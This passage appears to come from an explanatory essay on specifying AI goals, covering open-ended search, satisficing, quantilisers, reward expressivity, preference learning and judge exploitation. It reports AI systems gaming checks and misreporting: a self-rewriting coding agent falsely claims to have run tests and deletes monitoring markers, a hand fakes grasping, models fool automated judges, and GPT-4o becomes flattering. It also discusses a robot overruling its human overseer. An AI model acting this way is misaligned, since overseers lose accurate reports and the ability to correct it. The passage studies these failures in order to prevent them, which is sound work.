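Clune, who helped design POET, thinks open-ended methods like it are more likely to produce general intelligence than a search that scores intelligence directly. A direct search would need a definition and a measure of intelligence, which scientists and philosophers have failed to find for centuries. Even a good test would give almost no guidance early in the search. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagine selecting bacteria by their performance on IQ tests. Every bacterium would fail, so there would be no basis for choosing which ones to keep.

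The score would probably mislead the search as well. Clune points out that nobody would have invented the microwave oven by rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year. The technology came from research on radar. He expects a search for general intelligence to need similar detours, which would earn low scores for intelligence.

"Survive" avoids the first problem, since even bacteria differ in how well they survive, but it can still be deceptive. A robot that is safest on its charger must take more risk to discover anything better. Clune's argument is also weaker when a system already has some of the desired ability. He accepts that designers can aim directly at a task if the learner is close to mastering it, and test results are a useful guide for training a language model that already answers half the questions.

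POET doesn't remove scores either. Each network still learns from a score for crossing its course quickly, and could exploit that score. The designers also decided what a course could contain, so no run could produce a door or a game of chess. Clune wants a generator that could create any environment, but admits he doesn't know what its reward should be. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original POET still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

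More recent systems combine an archive with an ordinary score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It keeps earlier versions, including some that score poorly, and can return to any of them and try a different change. Its score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%. It did worse when it could build only on its latest version, which supports Lehman and Stanley's claim that useful intermediate steps don't always look like progress.

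### Creativity and control

The less a designer specifies, the harder it is to predict what a search will produce. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between what a designer wants, the pressure that drives the search, and the incentives of the agents the search produces. In ordinary optimisation, designers at least try to make the pressure match what they want, but in open-ended search they often choose a pressure that they only hope will produce it. For example, someone who wants a helpful artificial intelligence might select for survival and reproduction, neither of which requires it to be helpful.

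Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency chooses the projects and restricts what scientists can share, which makes the society safer but might prevent it from ever developing the technology. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that any system of innovation faces some version of this trade-off.

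Examples from biology support both optimism and caution. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes redirect what evolution has made. But when Australians released cane toads to control a pest, the toads did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest.

Novelty search has a more immediate safety problem, because it has to try a behaviour to measure how new it is. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs in a new way gets a high score. A minimal criterion can stop that robot from reproducing, but only after it has fallen. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for this problem, in which a search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

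Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether designers should always want close control. People have created art, friendship and justice by pursuing more than reproduction, and they suggest it might be good for artificial agents to outgrow the pressure that produced them too. But an agent that outgrows "survive" might adopt a worse goal, and nothing in open-ended search favours the better outcome. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations for making such search safe.

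### Keeping a battery between 40% and 80%

A designer who keeps the objective can limit how much the optimiser can gain from it. Animals keep their temperature and blood sugar within certain ranges (homeostasis), and an engineer can set a similar range for a battery.

Suppose Ruth starts by giving the robot a point for each percentage point of charge it holds, including charge in spare batteries. Ten full batteries earn 1,000 points, and an eleventh adds another 100. She then changes the rule to one point for each step that the robot's main battery is between 40% and 80%. A robot at 60% already earns the maximum and would lose points by charging to 90%, so it now has a reason to leave the charger. Spare batteries no longer earn points in themselves.

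They may still be useful as a means, and so may spare chargers. Suppose each charger has a 10% chance of failing during the day, independently of the others, and the robot stays in range as long as at least one works. The last column of the table subtracts half a percentage point for every charger after the first.

| Chargers | Chance of staying in range | At least 95%? | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
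| 1 | 90% | No | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | Yes | 98.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | Yes | 98.9% |
| 4 | 99.99% | Yes | 98.49% |

If the robot maximises its chance of staying in range, it will keep adding chargers, just as the robot whose risk halved with each reserve kept adding reserves. Its incentive to add more is weaker than when it earned points for charge, because the second charger raises that chance by 9 percentage points and the fourth by only 0.09.

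The economist Herbert Simon called stopping at a good enough option "satisficing". Ruth could limit how certain the robot has to be by asking for at least a 95% chance of staying in range and giving no credit for anything higher. The robot would then have no reason to get more than two chargers. The target range of 40% to 80% is also a kind of "good enough", but it applies only to the battery's charge, so without the 95% threshold the robot could always gain by becoming a little more certain of staying in range.

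A satisficing robot has no reason to stop at two chargers either, because two, three and fifty all meet the threshold. A penalty for each charger would give it a way to choose between them. If the robot maximises its chance minus the penalty in the table, it stops at three. It still has a reason to protect those three, though, and if the penalty covers only chargers, it might lock everyone else out of the room to protect them.

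A short horizon removes some of the remaining incentive. If the robot only has to stay in range for the next hour and fetching another charger takes two hours, it has no reason to fetch one. An owner who needs the robot for a year can't rely on this.

Another approach limits the search instead of the goal. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might follow, and picks one at random from the best-scoring tenth. No plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was among the ordinary ones. If one ordinary plan in a million involves stealing a neighbour's charger and that plan scores best, a maximiser will choose it every time, but the quantiliser will choose it at most once in 100,000 decisions on average. The guarantee is weaker if harmful plans are common among the ordinary ones, or if the robot makes a great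 many decisions.

Designers also have to get the agent to stay within the limit. *BioBlue* (2025) tested language models on simple tasks, some of which required keeping a quantity near a target. The models often did this at first, but in some trials they later began to increase the quantity without limit. Stating a bounded goal in a prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a model will keep treating it as bounded.

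### What one reward cannot express

An ordinary reward function can't express the rule "stay in range with at least 95% probability, and get no credit for more". If staying in range earns more than leaving it, a higher chance of staying in range always has a higher expected reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways to specify a goal. For every pair, they proved whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

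One of the 17, the reward machine, adds a small memory to the reward. Suppose Ruth wants the robot to pick up a pellet and then take it to the charger, but the robot's sensors don't show whether it is carrying one. Her reward machine has two states, "searching" and "returning". In the "searching" state, reaching the charger earns nothing, and picking up a pellet switches the machine to "returning". Reaching the charger then earns a point and switches the machine back to "searching". An ordinary reward for reaching the charger would give the robot a point whether or not it had brought a pellet.

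| Method | How it scores a policy | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Average per step over infinite time | Ignores differences that appear only early on |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement such as "always safe" is true | Can't rank three different outcomes when nothing is left to chance |
| Reward machine | Discounted rewards that depend on a small memory | Can't make a tiny change in behaviour cause a sudden jump in the score |
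| Threshold on the expected total | Pass or fail, or another function of the expected discounted reward | Can't express some goals that need a reward machine's memory |

A "never die" score needs a sudden jump, because adding a tiny chance of a fatal action at every step reduces the probability of living for ever from 1 to 0. Linear temporal logic can express this score, but a reward machine can't. Subramani and colleagues prove that each of the four methods in the table can express some goal that the other three can't. So can a fifth method, which rewards or penalises randomness in the agent's choices. The most expressive of the 17 methods can rank policies in almost any way, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm could optimise them in general.

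Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study in more detail what an ordinary reward can't express. They start with goals that combine several objectives. Suppose Owen wants the robot to have at least a 95% chance of surviving the day and, if it meets that condition, to collect as many pellets as possible.

| Policy | Chance of survival | Pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% | 50 |
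| Moderate | 96% | 20 |
| Timid | 99% | 10 |

Owen prefers the moderate policy to the timid one, and both to the bold one. No single score that values each percentage point of survival at a fixed number of pellets can produce this ranking. The moderate policy scores higher than the bold one only if six points of survival are worth more than 30 pellets, which is more than five pellets per point. It scores higher than the timid one only if three points are worth less than ten pellets, which is less than about 3.3 per point.

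Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several only if the designer wants to add them up with fixed weights. A single reward therefore can't express Owen's rule, except when every policy or no policy passes the threshold. It also generally can't express a rule that gives survival absolute priority and uses pellets to break ties, or one that scores a robot by whichever of its objectives is going worst.

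A single reward can't generally express caution about risk either. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such preferences by making each additional point worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, no reward per step can apply this adjustment to the total in every possible history. The owner who preferred a certain 5,000 steps of life to a small chance of 100,000 faces the same difficulty.

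The third kind of goal concerns what an agent could do. "Always be able to return to the charger" seems a sensible rule for a robot that has to survive, and it doesn't require the robot to go back or hoard anything. In a building Ruth knows, she could list the places from which the robot can't reach the charger and penalise it for entering them. But the list would be wrong in another building, and no ordinary reward expresses the rule in every building.

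Both papers require a reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward is usually enough if the designer only needs one particular policy to rank first and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. They require the full ranking because training seldom finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too. Many of the goals they study can also be learned with specialised algorithms.

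Richer specifications let designers write down goals they already have clearly in mind. Such specifications can't supply a condition the designer has forgotten, and writing a goal down exactly doesn't make it learnable, as the "always stay safe" example showed.

### Letting people decide what counts

People who can't define a goal may still recognise it when they see it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, in each of which a person watched two short clips and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and supplied the robot's reward. Ruth could do the same for "survive" without writing a formula, by comparing a clip of a robot that sits on its charger all day with one of a robot that works until its battery is low and then recharges.

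A reward model can learn only from what people notice. In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Skalse and Abate add that most methods for learning rewards are designed to find an ordinary reward function. If Owen's answers follow his 95% rule, such a method can't reproduce his preferences exactly, however many clips he watches.

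People can also guide an open-ended search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) adds human choices to novelty search in deceptive mazes. Ecoffet and colleagues cite such work as evidence that human input can make the search more efficient, but warn that this input can be too expensive on a large scale. They suggest training models of human preferences to replace some of the human judgments.

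OMNI, a method from 2023, uses a language model to predict which new tasks people would find interesting, given what an agent can already do. A reward for information gain doesn't account for whether the information matters, so an agent can be rewarded as much for studying the grain of the floorboards as for locating a charger. A language model can help because the human writing it was trained on reflects that people usually care more about the charger. The model's judgements replace a formula for interest, but any mistakes in them also affect what the agent learns.

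### A robot that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should not treat any stated objective as final. In his proposal, a robot tries to satisfy people's preferences, but starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from what people do. If Ruth told such a robot to survive, it would treat the instruction as evidence about her wishes. It could infer that she probably wants it to keep working, and probably doesn't want it to take her neighbour's batteries.

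Uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering taking spare motors from a storeroom. Ruth gains 10 if she wants this and loses 20 if she doesn't. The robot can act at once, or it can propose the plan and let Ruth stop it. If she stops it, she gains and loses nothing. The table shows the expected result for Ruth.

| Robot's confidence that Ruth approves | Act at once | Let Ruth decide, if she never makes mistakes | Let Ruth decide, if she is wrong 5% of the time |
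|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the robot is 70% confident that its plan is good, it does much better by letting Ruth decide, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. At 99% confidence, it should still ask her if she never makes mistakes. But if she is wrong 5% of the time, it should overrule her, because she is more likely to stop a good plan than to catch a bad one. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, and it may be confident but wrong. If it had learned from biased evidence or ruled out the correct interpretation from the start, it would overrule Ruth when she most needed to stop it.

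Russell's proposal deals with the literal-minded robot better than any fixed formula. It still needs a good account of how behaviour reveals preferences, since Ruth may act against her own interests when she is tired or misinformed. It also has to combine her preferences with Owen's, and uncertainty about what each of them wants doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

### When the judge becomes the target

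If a judge supplies the reward, an optimiser can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. The ratings measured whether users liked an answer, which is only a proxy for whether it helped them.

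Automated judges can also reward empty answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied language models that compare an answer with a correct one and decide whether it deserves a reward. The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to produce only short opening phrases, such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Several widely used models could make the same mistake, sometimes in response to a single punctuation mark. Training a judge on empty answers made it much harder to fool in this way, but designers can train it only on tricks they have already discovered.

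The Darwin Gödel Machine exploited a simpler check. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run software tests when they hadn't, so the researchers asked for versions that did this less. Their checker looked for markers that showed when the agent had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, although the researchers had told it not to change them. The archive of earlier versions helped the researchers trace what had happened but didn't prevent it.

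Capable agents may also study the judge deliberately, as the OpenAI agents that Greenblatt investigated tried to do. A designer can keep a judge's workings secret or use several different judges, but an agent that gains by fooling a judge has a reason to find out how it works.
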